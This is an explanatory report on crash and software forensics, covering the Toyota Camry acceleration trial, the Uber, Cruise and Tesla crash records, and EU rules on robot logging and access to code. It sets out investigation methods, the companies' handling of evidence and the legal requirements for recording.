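In September 2007 Jean Bookout, aged 76, was leaving a highway in Oklahoma in a 2005 Camry when the car failed to slow down. She pulled the parking brake, and the rear tyres left skid marks of 150 and 25 feet, according to Safety Research & Strategies (2013), a consultancy critical of both Toyota and NHTSA. The car crossed the road at the bottom of the ramp and hit an embankment. Her passenger, Barbara Schwarz, died. Bookout and Schwarz's family sued Toyota. Before the trial, the company maintained that there were "no real-world scenarios" in which its electronics could cause unintended acceleration, according to Claims Journal (2013).

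Michael Barr, an embedded software consultant, led the plaintiffs' review of the code. His trial slides, *2005 Camry L4 Software Analysis*, describe about 18 months of access in a secure room in Maryland, under confidentiality agreements. Safety Research & Strategies says the access lasted more than 20 months, and adds that guards made sure nobody carried paper in or out, or wore a belt or watch.

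| | NASA | Barr's team |
|---|---|---|
| Client | The regulator | The plaintiffs |
| Time with the code | About 4 months | About 18 months |
| Main focus | 2005 Camry, main processor | 2005 Camry, main processor and monitor chip; also other models |
| Question | Could the electronics explain drivers' complaints? | Was the software defective, and did it cause this crash? |
| Answer | No software cause found, but not ruled out | Yes, and probably |

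A second expert, Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University, testified about Toyota's design. He called any safety-critical system unsafe if it has a single point of failure, meaning one part whose failure can make the whole system dangerous (District Court of Oklahoma County, *Transcript of Afternoon Trial Proceedings*, 2013). The usual remedy is to have two independent computers, each with its own sensors. They keep running if their pedal readings are close, such as 15 and 16 degrees, but shut down or restart if the readings are far apart, such as 16 and 30. Toyota had two chips, but they shared a component that converted sensor voltages into numbers, and many of the safety checks ran on the same processors they were checking. Koopman compared such self-checking to proofreading one's own paper, which always leaves a typo somewhere.

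This was a different question from NASA's. An engineer can show that a design fails to contain faults without finding the bug that causes one. NASA had explicitly excluded Toyota's standards and processes for managing such hazards from its study.

On 24 October 2013 the jury found Toyota liable. It awarded $1.5 million each to Bookout and Schwarz's family, according to KGOU's *Punitive Settlement Reached In Oklahoma Toyota Case* (2013). Toyota had won three earlier trials, and this was the first jury to accept that faulty electronics could make one of its cars accelerate, the Los Angeles Times' *Jury hits Toyota with $3-million verdict in sudden acceleration death case* (2013) reported. The District Court of Oklahoma County's *Verdict Form* records that the jury found Toyota had acted in "reckless disregard" of Bookout's rights, but rejected her deceit claim and did not find malice. The next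 day, before the jury could decide on punitive damages, the parties reached a confidential settlement, according to Claims Journal's *Toyota Settles Acceleration Case After $3M Verdict* (2013). Toyota still "strongly" disagreed with the verdict, according to its statement in Jalopnik's *Toyota Statement On Bookout Trial* (2013).

### How a task could stop unnoticed

Barr's main theory concerned one of 24 programs, called tasks, that were all supposed to keep running on the Camry's main processor. Its real name remained secret, so the court called it Task X. The alleged fault works like this:

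1. Task X reads the accelerator pedal and stores a throttle command in memory, for example "20 per cent open". It normally updates this number every few thousandths of a second.
2. Another task reads the number and drives the motor that opens the throttle.
3. The operating system, which decides what runs next, keeps a list with one bit for each task, a 1 if the task should run and a 0 if it should not. A software bug or an electrical disturbance changes Task X's bit to 0.
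4. Task X stops. Its last command stays in memory and the motor task continues to obey it, so moving the accelerator pedal has no effect.

Toyota had built in several layers of protection against such faults. Barr argued that each had a gap:

| Protection | What it should do | Alleged gap |
|---|---|---|
| Second copies of important data | Reveal a value that has changed by accident | Toyota kept no second copy of the task list or the throttle command |
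| Fail-safe modes | Limit the engine's power after a fault | All five ran inside Task X |
| Watchdog timer | Restart the computer when software stops checking in | A timer routine checked in even when Task X had stopped |
| Monitor chip | Detect errors in the main processor | It did not know what the driver wanted, and one check reacted only when the driver pressed or released the brake |

Engineers stopped Task X on purpose in test cars. In one test, the driver's foot was already on the brake when the task stopped. No protection acted for more than 30 seconds, until the driver lifted their foot completely off the brake, which few people would do in a runaway car.

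NASA had considered a fault of this general kind but relied on incorrect information. Its report lists error-correcting memory, which repairs changed bits, among the car's defences. According to Barr, Toyota had told NASA that the main processor had this protection, but the 2005 Camry did not. The program also used a stack, a region of working memory that can overflow into neighbouring data. Toyota had told NASA that the program used at most 41 per cent of its stack, but Barr calculated 94 per cent.

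NASA also never received the code for the monitor chip. The parts maker Denso wrote that code, and Toyota did not keep a copy. A right to inspect a manufacturer's code can therefore miss a critical component unless it also covers suppliers.

### A possible fault and the cause of a crash

The tests showed what could happen if Task X stopped, but not that it had stopped in Bookout's car. Barr conceded that nobody could identify the specific defect with complete certainty, and blamed Toyota's design, which erased the evidence when the driver restarted the engine. The case for a software fault was therefore indirect. The skid marks and Schwarz's account suggested that Bookout had been braking, photographs showed no floor mat trapping the pedal, and inspections found no mechanical problem.

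The theory also fits the crash less well than the steps above suggest. If Bookout's foot was on the accelerator when Task X stopped, then pressing the brake should have triggered the monitor chip's check and closed the throttle. If she was already braking with her foot off the accelerator, Task X should have stored an idle command before it stopped. Either way, something else must also have gone wrong. The check could have failed, or a second memory error could have changed the throttle command. Barr argued that the check was not fully reliable and that one memory error often leads to others. Both failures are plausible, but there was no record of either in this car.

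Graham Esdale, one of Bookout's lawyers, said of the skid marks that Toyota "just couldn't explain those away", according to Safety Research & Strategies. The marks are good evidence of braking, and a driver can brake hard and still fail to stop. NASA had found that pumping the brakes at large throttle openings reduces or removes the power assistance. Koopman (2014) later put the average force needed to hold such a car against a wide-open throttle at about 175 pounds. But the marks don't show whether the problem was a stopped software task or an electrical fault in the pedal.

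A civil jury decides only what is more likely than not, and on the Bookout verdict form jurors had to decide whether Toyota was liable for a defective product, not which defect caused the crash. The verdict therefore doesn't establish whether Task X stopped, and neither does NASA's report.

A very small log could have shown whether Task X stopped before the crash. A list of which of the 24 tasks are running takes three bytes, so saving it ten times a second for a minute would need 1,800 bytes. The recorder would have to run on separate hardware and keep its data after a restart. NASA observed that neither the car nor any diagnostic tool could recover the state of the software before an incident, and the 2005 Camry's event data recorder stored nothing from before a crash.

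### Inspection under secrecy, deposit and publication

Both teams had access to the code under secrecy. This arrangement protects trade secrets well and can uncover serious problems, but outsiders cannot check the work. Safety Research & Strategies (2011), responding to the NASA study, complained that NHTSA had made it extremely difficult for independent experts to find out how the two agencies had reached their conclusions. Barr's slides are public, but his full report is not, so another engineer cannot test his theory against the code. The engineering consultancy Exponent (2010) also listed a source-code review in a draft report on Toyota's throttle, and marked the report as containing confidential material.

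Secrecy is also expensive for victims. Four engineers working for more than a year would cost more than most injured people could recover in damages. The work made financial sense partly because the plaintiffs in hundreds of similar lawsuits against Toyota could share the bill. The family of someone injured by a rare type of care robot would have to pay for it alone, unless a regulator had its own right to the code, as some European laws now provide.

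A manufacturer could instead deposit its code with a trusted third party when it sells the product. The European Parliament proposed this in 2017 for the maintenance of medical devices, but it would help accident investigators too. A useful deposit would contain more than the main program:

- code from suppliers, such as Denso's monitor chip
- every version sold, because a bug that the company fixed in version 2.2 may still be present in cars running version 2.1
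- the company's list of known faults
- the compiler and settings that turn the source code into the program on the chip

With the compiler and settings, the depositary can rebuild the program and compare it, bit by bit, with the one in the product. If they match, the source code is complete and the right version. Storage costs little, but somebody has to rebuild the program and decide who may see the code. A depositary holding the code of many manufacturers would also be an attractive target for thieves. Depositing the code would not have revealed the error in Toyota's statement about error-correcting memory, which somebody had to check on the hardware.

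Publishing the code gives the widest access, because anyone can read it without a court order. It also exposes trade secrets the most and could help attackers find weaknesses, which was the worry behind the British group's 2010 question about "script kiddies". Keeping code secret offers some protection, since extracting a program from a chip is difficult, but it also hides weaknesses from researchers who would report them.

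### The case for open-source safety software

Anyone may read the code of open-source software, and usually also change and reuse it. NASA noted that independent laboratories, universities and hobbyists had spent considerable time exploring possible faults in Toyota's system. Without the code, they could only experiment on the cars. Published code would have let them test Barr's theory, and let Toyota's supporters publish a detailed reply. Publishing code might also deter cheating like Volkswagen's, because a company could not easily publish a program that detects an emissions test.

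Good safety features can also spread more easily if their code is open. According to Barr, the 2005 Prius had a better watchdog than the Camry, and the cheaper 2005 Corolla had a stack check that the Camry lacked. A shared, public watchdog program would have made it easier to spread such improvements within Toyota and between manufacturers.

Critics reply that publishing code does not guarantee that anyone will read it carefully. The Heartbleed flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used open-source encryption library, went unnoticed for about two years, until 2014. Few volunteers would spend 18 months reading a throttle program, especially one documented in Japanese. Publishing the code also does not prove that a car is running it. A manufacturer that adopts a shared program still has to test it on its own hardware and accept responsibility for it.

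The trade-secret objection is stronger for some parts of a product than for others. A company may have spent years tuning its engine control, and rivals would gain from seeing it. A watchdog detects when another program has stopped, and customers are unlikely to choose a car for that feature. Robot makers could publish emergency-stop, watchdog and logging code, deposit the rest, and keep passwords and encryption keys out of both. This would not have exposed every fault alleged in the Camry, because Task X would probably have stayed private, but outsiders could have seen that the watchdog did not check whether Task X was running.

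### What changes with learned weights

Barr could identify a particular task, explain what it did and show which protections depended on it. A learned model controlling the throttle would have had no such readable task. Investigators would have had to rerun the exact version of the model on its recorded inputs, with the same software that had prepared those inputs.

Suppose a warehouse robot fails to stop for a worker crouching beside a shelf. Its detector gave the worker a score of 0.22, and the robot stops only above 0.5. An investigator reruns the saved camera image and gets 0.22 again, which confirms that they have the right model and input. Brightening the image raises the score to 0.71, while removing the shelf raises it only to 0.24, so poor light probably contributed to the error. The investigator still has to check whether the robot could have braked in time if the score had been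 0.71.

With a complete record, the investigator has better evidence in one respect than either Toyota team had, because it can establish what the model did in this accident, not merely what it might have done. Explaining the result in general terms is harder, since a few altered pictures do not show how the model treats every crouching person. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) sets mathematical limits on how well anyone can predict an AI system's actions in new surroundings from its past behaviour alone.

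Replay also depends on what the recorder saved, even in designs made for it, such as *NovaFabric* and *Traceable World State*, both from 2026. If a model's output is partly random, as a language model's often is, the recorder must save the random choices too. Otherwise the investigator can rerun the model many times and estimate how often it makes the same mistake, but cannot reproduce the one under investigation.

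A researcher might use interpretability tools to find a group of values inside the model that rises when a person is in view, suppress it, and rerun the image. If the score falls, those values contributed to the detection. This is stronger evidence than a correlation between the values and the score, but the group may also do other things, and other parts of the model may matter too. The test requires the model's weights, whereas anyone who can send images to the model can test altered pictures. The title of *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) refers to this difference in access, from seeing everything inside a system to seeing only its inputs and outputs.

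The three forms of access apply to weights too, but with different trade-offs. Publishing a detector's weights would let rivals copy an expensive product and let attackers search on their own computers for patterns that make a person invisible to it. Deposit is more attractive. A model with seven billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 14 GB, so keeping every released version is affordable. The robot's log should include a digital fingerprint of the version it was running, which the investigator can compare with the deposited copy. The replay should also run on a computer that the manufacturer does not control, since NASA's experience shows how easily an inspector can come to rely on a company's own answers.

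## Crash records of self-driving cars: Uber, Cruise and Tesla

The 2005 Camry kept no record of what its software was doing before a crash. Fully or partly self-driving cars save far more data, because their developers use it to improve the software. Officials and courts have also investigated accidents involving these cars more often than those involving any other kind of robot. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, a Tesla on Autopilot killed a woman in 2019, and a driverless Cruise taxi dragged a woman along a street in 2023. In each case, the company had the detailed record before anyone outside it did.

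### Uber in Tempe, March 2018

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. A Volvo that Uber had converted into a self-driving test car hit and killed her. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents without assigning blame, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's log. This timeline follows NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

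| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Prediction or action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | No predicted path, not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown | Switches between stationary and travelling along the next lane |
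| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; car plans to steer round it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; too late to steer round it; braking suppressed |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Alarm sounds; car plans to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | – | Operator takes the wheel |

The sensors detected Herzberg when she was about 350 feet away, but the software discarded an object's tracking history every time it changed the object's classification, so it kept losing the evidence that she was walking across the road. The software treated unknown objects as stationary and expected vehicles and bicycles to follow their lanes. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because the design did not allow for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

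Uber had also programmed a one-second pause before any emergency braking, so that the car would not brake violently at false alarms. The operator was supposed to take over during that second, but the car did not warn her when the pause began. After the pause, the software allowed hard braking only if it would prevent the collision, not if it would only soften the impact.

A rough calculation from the logged speeds suggests that removing the pause would not have prevented the collision. The software also limited how abruptly the car could brake, so braking from 1.2 seconds before impact would have cut the impact speed only from 39 to about 35 mph. Uber later quadrupled that limit, and under the new one the impact speed would have been about 23 mph. Recognising Herzberg earlier would have made much more difference. In Uber's own simulation, its September 2018 software started braking more than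 four seconds before the impact and avoided her.

Uber's system switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever Uber's system was driving, partly because the two sets of radars could interfere. Volvo simulated 20 variations of how Herzberg crossed the road and found that, with its braking system on, the car would have avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and Volvo had an interest in a favourable result.

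### The operator and the company

The operator told investigators that her personal phone had been in her purse and that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash. The tablet's data showed no such activity. A streaming service's records showed that her account had been playing a television programme throughout the drive. A camera facing her recorded her looking down six seconds before the impact and looking up about one second before it.

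The NTSB gave the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It named Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's crossing of the road and Arizona's insufficient oversight. Uber's self-driving division had no safety department or dedicated safety manager, and in autumn 2017 it had cut the crew of each car from two people to one. It could check videos of its operators but rarely did, although its checks between April 2017 and February 2018 had caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and prosecutors never charged Uber.

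Investigators found these management failures through interviews and company documents. The car's log could not have shown most of them. A log-based inquiry that examined only where the operator was looking would not have explained why nobody had corrected her habits.

Investigators also depended on Uber to read the log. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber supplied a summary of the data and a playback of the sensor readings, from which the investigators built their timeline. An NTSB investigator, an Uber executive and one from Volvo produced the report. Volvo's own control modules offered a partial check. They stored only 8 to 15 seconds of data, which matched Uber's record of how the car had moved but did not show how Uber's software had classified Herzberg.

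### Cruise in San Francisco, October 2023

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi hit her, stopped, then pulled forward about 20 feet with her underneath, seriously injuring her. In a statement carried by TipRanks, Cruise said the car had classified the collision as a side impact rather than a frontal one. Pulling out of traffic may be sensible after a minor side impact, but the car needed a rule against moving until it had located the person it hit.

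Cruise's recordings showed both the impact and the dragging. The next day, its staff met regulators and other officials and played, or tried to play, the video. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to review its conduct, concluded that poor internet connections had probably kept officials from seeing it clearly in three of the meetings. Staff did not mention the dragging aloud, according to ITS International's *Cruise says it 'fell woefully short' in aftermath of October 2023 collision*. The Verge Today's *Cruise pedestrian dragging video driverless report* reports that more than 100 employees knew of the dragging before the meeting with the San Francisco mayor's office.

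California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. The law firm Quinn Emanuel interviewed 88 employees and contractors, according to Self Drive News. It did not find evidence that anyone had intended to mislead regulators. Exponent, the engineering consultancy that had studied Toyota's throttle, analysed the crash.

That conclusion did not end the matter. In 2024 Cruise paid:

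- $112,500 to settle with California's utilities commission, which also licenses robotaxis
- $1.5 million to the road safety regulator NHTSA, because its written crash reports had left out the dragging
- $500,000 to resolve a criminal case, in which it admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation.

Cruise's fines were small for a company of its size, but it lost a great deal of trust. Several executives left, Cruise dismissed about a quarter of its workforce, and in December 2024 General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis. The crucial evidence was a video that nobody had needed to recover or decode, and one accurate sentence in the first report would have been enough to tell regulators what it showed.

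### The missing Tesla snapshot

George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, on 25 April 2019 with Autopilot engaged. This driver-assistance system controls steering and speed, but the driver must supervise it. McGee dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car crossed a T-junction at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, Insurance Journal (2026) reported. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the Tahoe. The crash killed Benavides Leon and severely injured Angulo.

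Within about three minutes, the car had packed its video and other crash data into one file, sent it to Tesla and deleted its own copy, according to a chronology in Electrek (2025), a news site sharply critical of Tesla's conduct in this case. Tesla calls such a file a snapshot. Its engineers can use a snapshot to make an "augmented video", which shows the camera footage overlaid with what the software had detected and the path it had planned.

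Two months later, a Florida police investigator took the car's computers to a Tesla service centre. Thadani and Siddiqui reported in the Washington Post article *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* that a technician copied some data to a thumb drive and told the investigator that the data was corrupted. The technician swore that he had never switched on the computer that held the snapshot. Tesla withdrew this testimony after finding evidence against it.

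Benavides Leon's family sued Tesla in 2021, and Angulo sued in 2022. They asked for the crash data in May 2023. Judge Beth Bloom described what followed in her *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025). Tesla found the front camera's videos and a diagnostic log. The indexes it used to locate such files had no entry for the snapshot, and it concluded that the car had never sent one. In August 2024 the plaintiffs obtained the computers from the police, and their experts recovered the whole snapshot and proof that Tesla had received it.

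Much of the recovery took place in a Starbucks near Miami airport. A hacker known as greentheonly, who had spent years taking Autopilot computers apart, worked from a forensic copy of the car's memory and found the file marked for deletion but not yet overwritten. Tesla had earlier suggested switching the computer on to see what it contained. An expert for the plaintiffs warned that this would start automatic processes, such as software updates, that could destroy the file.

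The plaintiffs accused Tesla of hiding the data and asked Bloom to decide the case, or at least the question of a defect, in their favour. She refused. In April 2025 she found that Tesla had been negligent but that there was not enough evidence that it had deliberately withheld the data, and ordered it to pay the plaintiffs' costs of obtaining and analysing the data. According to Thadani and Siddiqui, a manager on the Autopilot team testified that somebody at Tesla had probably acted to delete the central copy. That is hard to reconcile with Tesla's later acknowledgement that the data had been on its servers all along.

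### What the snapshot proved

The augmented video showed the Tesla detecting a vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian about 116 feet away, while planning a path straight through the Tahoe. The plaintiffs also argued that separate log data would show the radar detecting the Tahoe from more than 350 feet away.

A car at 62 mph covers about 91 feet a second. It needs roughly 160 feet to stop with hard braking on a dry road, and a driver who takes a second and a half to respond to a warning travels another 136 feet before braking. A warning at 350 feet could therefore have allowed McGee to stop. At 170 feet, a warning would have come too late, and only immediate automatic braking might have stopped the car in time.

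Tesla's lawyer, Joel Smith, told the jury that the video was "an amazingly helpful piece of information", because it showed that an attentive driver would have had time to react. The plaintiffs' lawyer pointed to the lack of a warning that the road was ending. The video is consistent with both arguments. Tesla also argued that McGee had been pressing the accelerator, which overrides Autopilot's speed control. A record can establish that the pedal was down, but the jury had to judge whether a safe system should have warned him anyway.

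On 1 August 2025 the jury put 67 per cent of the fault on McGee and 33 per cent on Tesla. It set compensation at about $129 million, of which Tesla owed roughly $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. Tesla's total of $243 million was about four times the $60 million for which the plaintiffs had offered to settle, according to Fortune (2025). A person familiar with Tesla's thinking told Thadani and Siddiqui that the dispute over the data, for which Bloom ordered Tesla to pay legal fees, had probably had a significant effect on the verdict.

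Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which supports Tesla, lists the case as pending. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that a company should not face such punitive damages when the jury held the driver mainly responsible. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to overturn the judgment or at least cap the punitive damages at three times Tesla's share of the compensation. The cap would reduce the total to about $172 million.

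### Who held the evidence

| | Uber | Cruise | Tesla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who held the record | Uber, with some data in Volvo's modules | Cruise | Tesla, with a deleted but recoverable copy in the car |
| Who could read it | Uber, which supplied a playback to the NTSB | Cruise, and later the firms it hired | Tesla, and the plaintiffs' experts after five years |
| What it established | The system detected Herzberg but never predicted her path | The taxi dragged the woman after stopping | The car detected the Tahoe and a pedestrian, and planned a path through the Tahoe |
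| What it left open | How to divide responsibility between operator and company | Whether staff meant to mislead regulators | Whether the system or the driver should have prevented the crash |

How quickly outsiders learned the facts depended most on cooperation. The NTSB published its full account 20 months after the Tempe crash, while the Tesla plaintiffs needed five and a half years just to obtain the file. This is partly because the NTSB is a public investigator with statutory powers, while the plaintiffs were asking their opponent for evidence to use against it. US law also bars the use of NTSB reports in lawsuits for damages.

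A manufacturer's record can also clear the manufacturer. More recently, a Tesla crashed into a house in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman. The NTSB found that the driver had fully pressed the accelerator and overridden Autopilot, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*. But a company that can find helpful data faster than harmful data has an advantage in court, even if it does nothing dishonest.

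### Event data recorders

Most modern cars also contain an event data recorder, which stores a few seconds of data around a crash. US rules do not require manufacturers to fit one, but specify what it must record if they do. The traditional minimum is five seconds of speed, accelerator and brake data before impact, recorded twice a second. In December 2024 NHTSA adopted a rule that raises this to 20 seconds, recorded ten times a second. The rule originally gave most manufacturers until September 2027 to comply.

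The recorder's data are easier for an independent investigator to access than a Tesla snapshot, because manufacturers must make a tool for reading the recorder commercially available. Under a 2015 federal law, the data belong to the car's owner or lessee, and others generally need consent or a court order to obtain them. An injured pedestrian would therefore still have to go to court if the owner refused.

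An event data recorder would have been of limited use in Tempe. It could have shown that nobody braked before the impact, but not that the software had classified Herzberg as a vehicle and then as a bicycle. It might not have saved any data, because such recorders are triggered by an airbag or a sudden change of speed, and hitting a pedestrian barely slows a heavy car. The longer recording period would help in crashes like McGee's, by showing when the driver last touched the pedals.

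### The recorder in United Nations rules

UN Regulation No. 157, which took effect in 2021, requires a different device. It covers cars that drive themselves in a motorway lane and let the driver stop watching the road. Each must have a data storage system for automated driving, which records who or what was in control. The entries include:

- the system switching on or off, and the reason it switched off
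- a request for the driver to take over
- the driver overriding the system
- the start and end of an emergency manoeuvre
- a detected collision or a serious failure.

Each entry includes the date, the time to within about a second, and the software version. The device must hold about 2,500 entries, or roughly six months of use, before it overwrites the oldest. Because it saves events instead of continuous readings, it needs very little storage and reveals little about passengers.

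This record would quickly settle whether the automation was on. In the Tempe crash, it would have shown that Uber's system was driving until the operator took the wheel. It would not have recorded the system's changing classifications, and timestamps accurate to a second could not have measured the gap between the alarm and the operator's reaction. An investigator would still need the kind of action history that Winfield and Jirotka proposed for robots in general.

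Regulation No. 157 also leaves out many of the cars that need it. The United States does not apply UN vehicle regulations, and the rule does not cover systems like Autopilot, which a driver must constantly supervise. In January 2026 a UN working party agreed on draft rules for automated driving that are broader and cover driverless vehicles.

### Crash reporting in the United States

NHTSA has required companies to report crashes since June 2021, under a Standing General Order. The order applies if an automated driving system, or a driver-assistance system like Autopilot, was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. A company therefore cannot exclude a crash because the system switched itself off, or the driver took over, just before the collision. The order would have covered the crash that killed Herzberg, although the operator disengaged the system 0.02 seconds before impact.

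In June 2025 NHTSA relaxed the order. Companies now have five days to report the most serious crashes, instead of one day followed by an update. They no longer have to report a driver-assistance crash just because a vehicle was towed, and they must report an automated car's minor crash only if damage exceeds $1,000. The longer deadline may make first reports more accurate, since staff have more time to examine the recordings. Because the order now covers fewer crashes, recent crash numbers are harder to compare with older ones.

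The order requires a company to describe a crash, but not to hand over the log. Companies can also ask NHTSA to keep the narrative and the software version confidential, as Tesla has routinely done. The Cruise case shows the weakness of relying on descriptions, because regulators could punish Cruise for leaving out the dragging only after they learned of it some other way. Requiring companies to attach the recording to their reports would be a modest change, and NHTSA could still keep the video private.

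### Reducing the manufacturer's control

In the Tesla case, the company that might have to pay for the crash also decided where to search for the evidence. Courts can penalise a company that withholds documents, but the process is slow. *Tesla Sanctioned For Withholding Docs In Fatal Crash Case* (Bolado, 2025) reports that in October 2025 a Florida state judge sanctioned Tesla in a different fatal crash case for repeatedly failing to produce test documents. According to Electrek, that judge found that Tesla had deliberately disregarded court orders. Electrek's later article on the attorneys general mistakenly attributes this finding to the Benavides case, where Bloom found only negligence.

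In Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla's Liability in Crash Case* (2025), the lawyer Mike Nelson advises Tesla owners to tell their insurer to keep a wrecked car until somebody has worked out what happened, because an insurer that writes off the car may sell it for scrap, along with its computers. The evidence in the Benavides case survived only because the police had kept the parts for five years and nothing had overwritten the file. Greentheonly told Thadani and Siddiqui that Tesla has since tightened access, and that he could not extract the data from a similar crash today. Better security protects drivers' privacy and keeps out thieves, but it also removes the only independent way the plaintiffs had to get the evidence.

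A legal right to a copy of the crash data would be more dependable than a hacker's help. Soon after the crash, Tesla's server automatically confirmed to the car that the snapshot had arrived. If the law had required manufacturers to send that confirmation to the owner and the police as well, with the file's name and digital fingerprint, Tesla could not reasonably have concluded four years later that the car had sent nothing. The law could also require the manufacturer to keep the file until the deadline for lawsuits had passed, and to supply software that lets an outside expert replay it. European legislators have approached the same problem through court-ordered disclosure.

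## European law on robot logs and access to code

In 2017 the European Parliament asked for recorders in advanced robots and for access to their code after accidents. Parts of both proposals are now in three binding EU laws: the Machinery Regulation of 2023, and the AI Act and the Product Liability Directive of 2024. But most of the relevant duties do not apply yet. As of 5 December 2026, none of the three laws required manufacturers to fit warehouse robots with a log.

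| Law | What it provides | Start |
|---|---|---|
| Product Liability Directive | Disclosure of evidence in court, and a presumption of defect if a company fails to disclose | 9 December 2026, for products marketed from that day |
| Machinery Regulation | Records of software changes and safety decisions; code for authorities | 20 January 2027 |
| AI Act, high-risk uses in listed fields | Automatic logs | 2 December 2027 |
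| AI Act, high-risk AI in products such as medical devices | Automatic logs | 2 August 2028 |
| AI requirements that the Commission must add to the Machinery Regulation | Logs and incident reports modelled on the AI Act | By 2 August 2028 |

### Logs and incident reports under the AI Act

The AI Act's rules on logs cover only "high-risk" systems. These include AI used in certain sensitive fields, such as hiring, and AI that keeps a product safe, if the product needs an independent assessment before sale.

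The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their life. The logs should help people notice when a system could become dangerous, and help its provider and user monitor it. The act lists minimum contents only for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces, so the manufacturer of a surgical robot would have to decide whether to log joint positions, camera images or decisions, and how often. The 2022 draft standard for an ethical black box would not settle these choices, because most of its fields are optional.

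Providers must keep the logs for at least six months, according to the copy of the act published by the Future of Life Institute. Deployers, the act's term for organisations that use a high-risk system, must also keep logs for six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* also requires an employer that uses such a system at work to notify the affected workers and their representatives.

The European Commission's *Article 73* sets the deadlines for reporting a serious incident. A provider has up to 15 days after learning of an incident, 10 days if somebody has died, and 2 days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. It may send an incomplete report first and finish it later. For medical devices, the duty to report covers only breaches of fundamental rights.

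Article 73 also protects evidence. If a high-risk toy robot injures a child, the company must tell the authorities before it retrains the robot's model or alters the system in any other way that could affect a later inquiry into the cause. The article does not forbid the change after that, so an authority that wants the original version has to respond quickly. The article also does not require the company to attach the log to its report, so a European regulator could receive a description as incomplete as Cruise's.

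The Future of Life Institute's *Article 73* gives 2 August 2026 as the start date for these reports. But the rules that determine which systems are high-risk do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so companies probably have nothing to report yet. The European Commission was supposed to issue guidance on reporting by August 2025, and published a draft that September, according to its *AI Act* (2025).

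### How the omnibus changed the dates and moved machinery

The later dates come from the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law that amends the AI Act. Parliament approved it in June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026). It entered into force on 27 July 2026, as the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes, six days before the first high-risk duties would have applied. In the preamble, the European Union blames the delay on technical standards that were not ready and member states that were slow to appoint authorities.

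A grace period extends the delay for existing designs. If a company sells the first unit of a surgical robot to a private clinic in July 2028, it can still sell identical units in 2035 without meeting the AI Act's logging rule. The exemption ends if the company significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

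The omnibus also stopped most of the AI Act from applying directly to machinery. Without this change, a robot with high-risk AI would have had to satisfy both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation. The Commission must instead add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, by KAN, a German body that deals with occupational safety standards, legislators received the change at short notice and it "long remained contentious".

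The Commission's additions must reflect the AI Act's articles on logging, how long providers keep logs, monitoring after sale and incident reports. The list leaves out Article 26, so the omnibus does not require the Commission to make a warehouse operator keep its robots' logs.

Incident reporting will also be hard to require, because the Commission has to put the new requirements in an annex that the Machinery Regulation defines as covering the "design and construction" of machines. An engineer can design a robot to keep a log, but reporting an injury within 15 days is a task for the company after the sale. The Commission will have to word the reporting duty so that it stays within the annex's scope.

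### What machines must record from January 2027

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), already includes rules on recording. According to *EU Machinery Regulation*, a guide from the software vendor Onix, the regulation becomes mandatory on 20 January 2027, and manufacturers may follow the 2006 directive until then.

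Every machine's control system must be able to log interventions and the versions of safety software uploaded after the sale. The log must cover five years after each upload. A machine with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that can work with varying autonomy must also record data on the decisions of its safety software and keep these data for one year after collecting them. For example, a warehouse robot's version log might show that an engineer installed version 2.2 of the person detector on 4 May, and its decision record might show that on 1 June the detector gave a worker a score of 0.22 and the robot kept moving.

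A machine must also be able to identify its safety software at any time and collect evidence of any change to its software, authorised or not. It should therefore record a change like the one Vanderelst and Winfield made to a single line of code to make a helpful robot aggressive.

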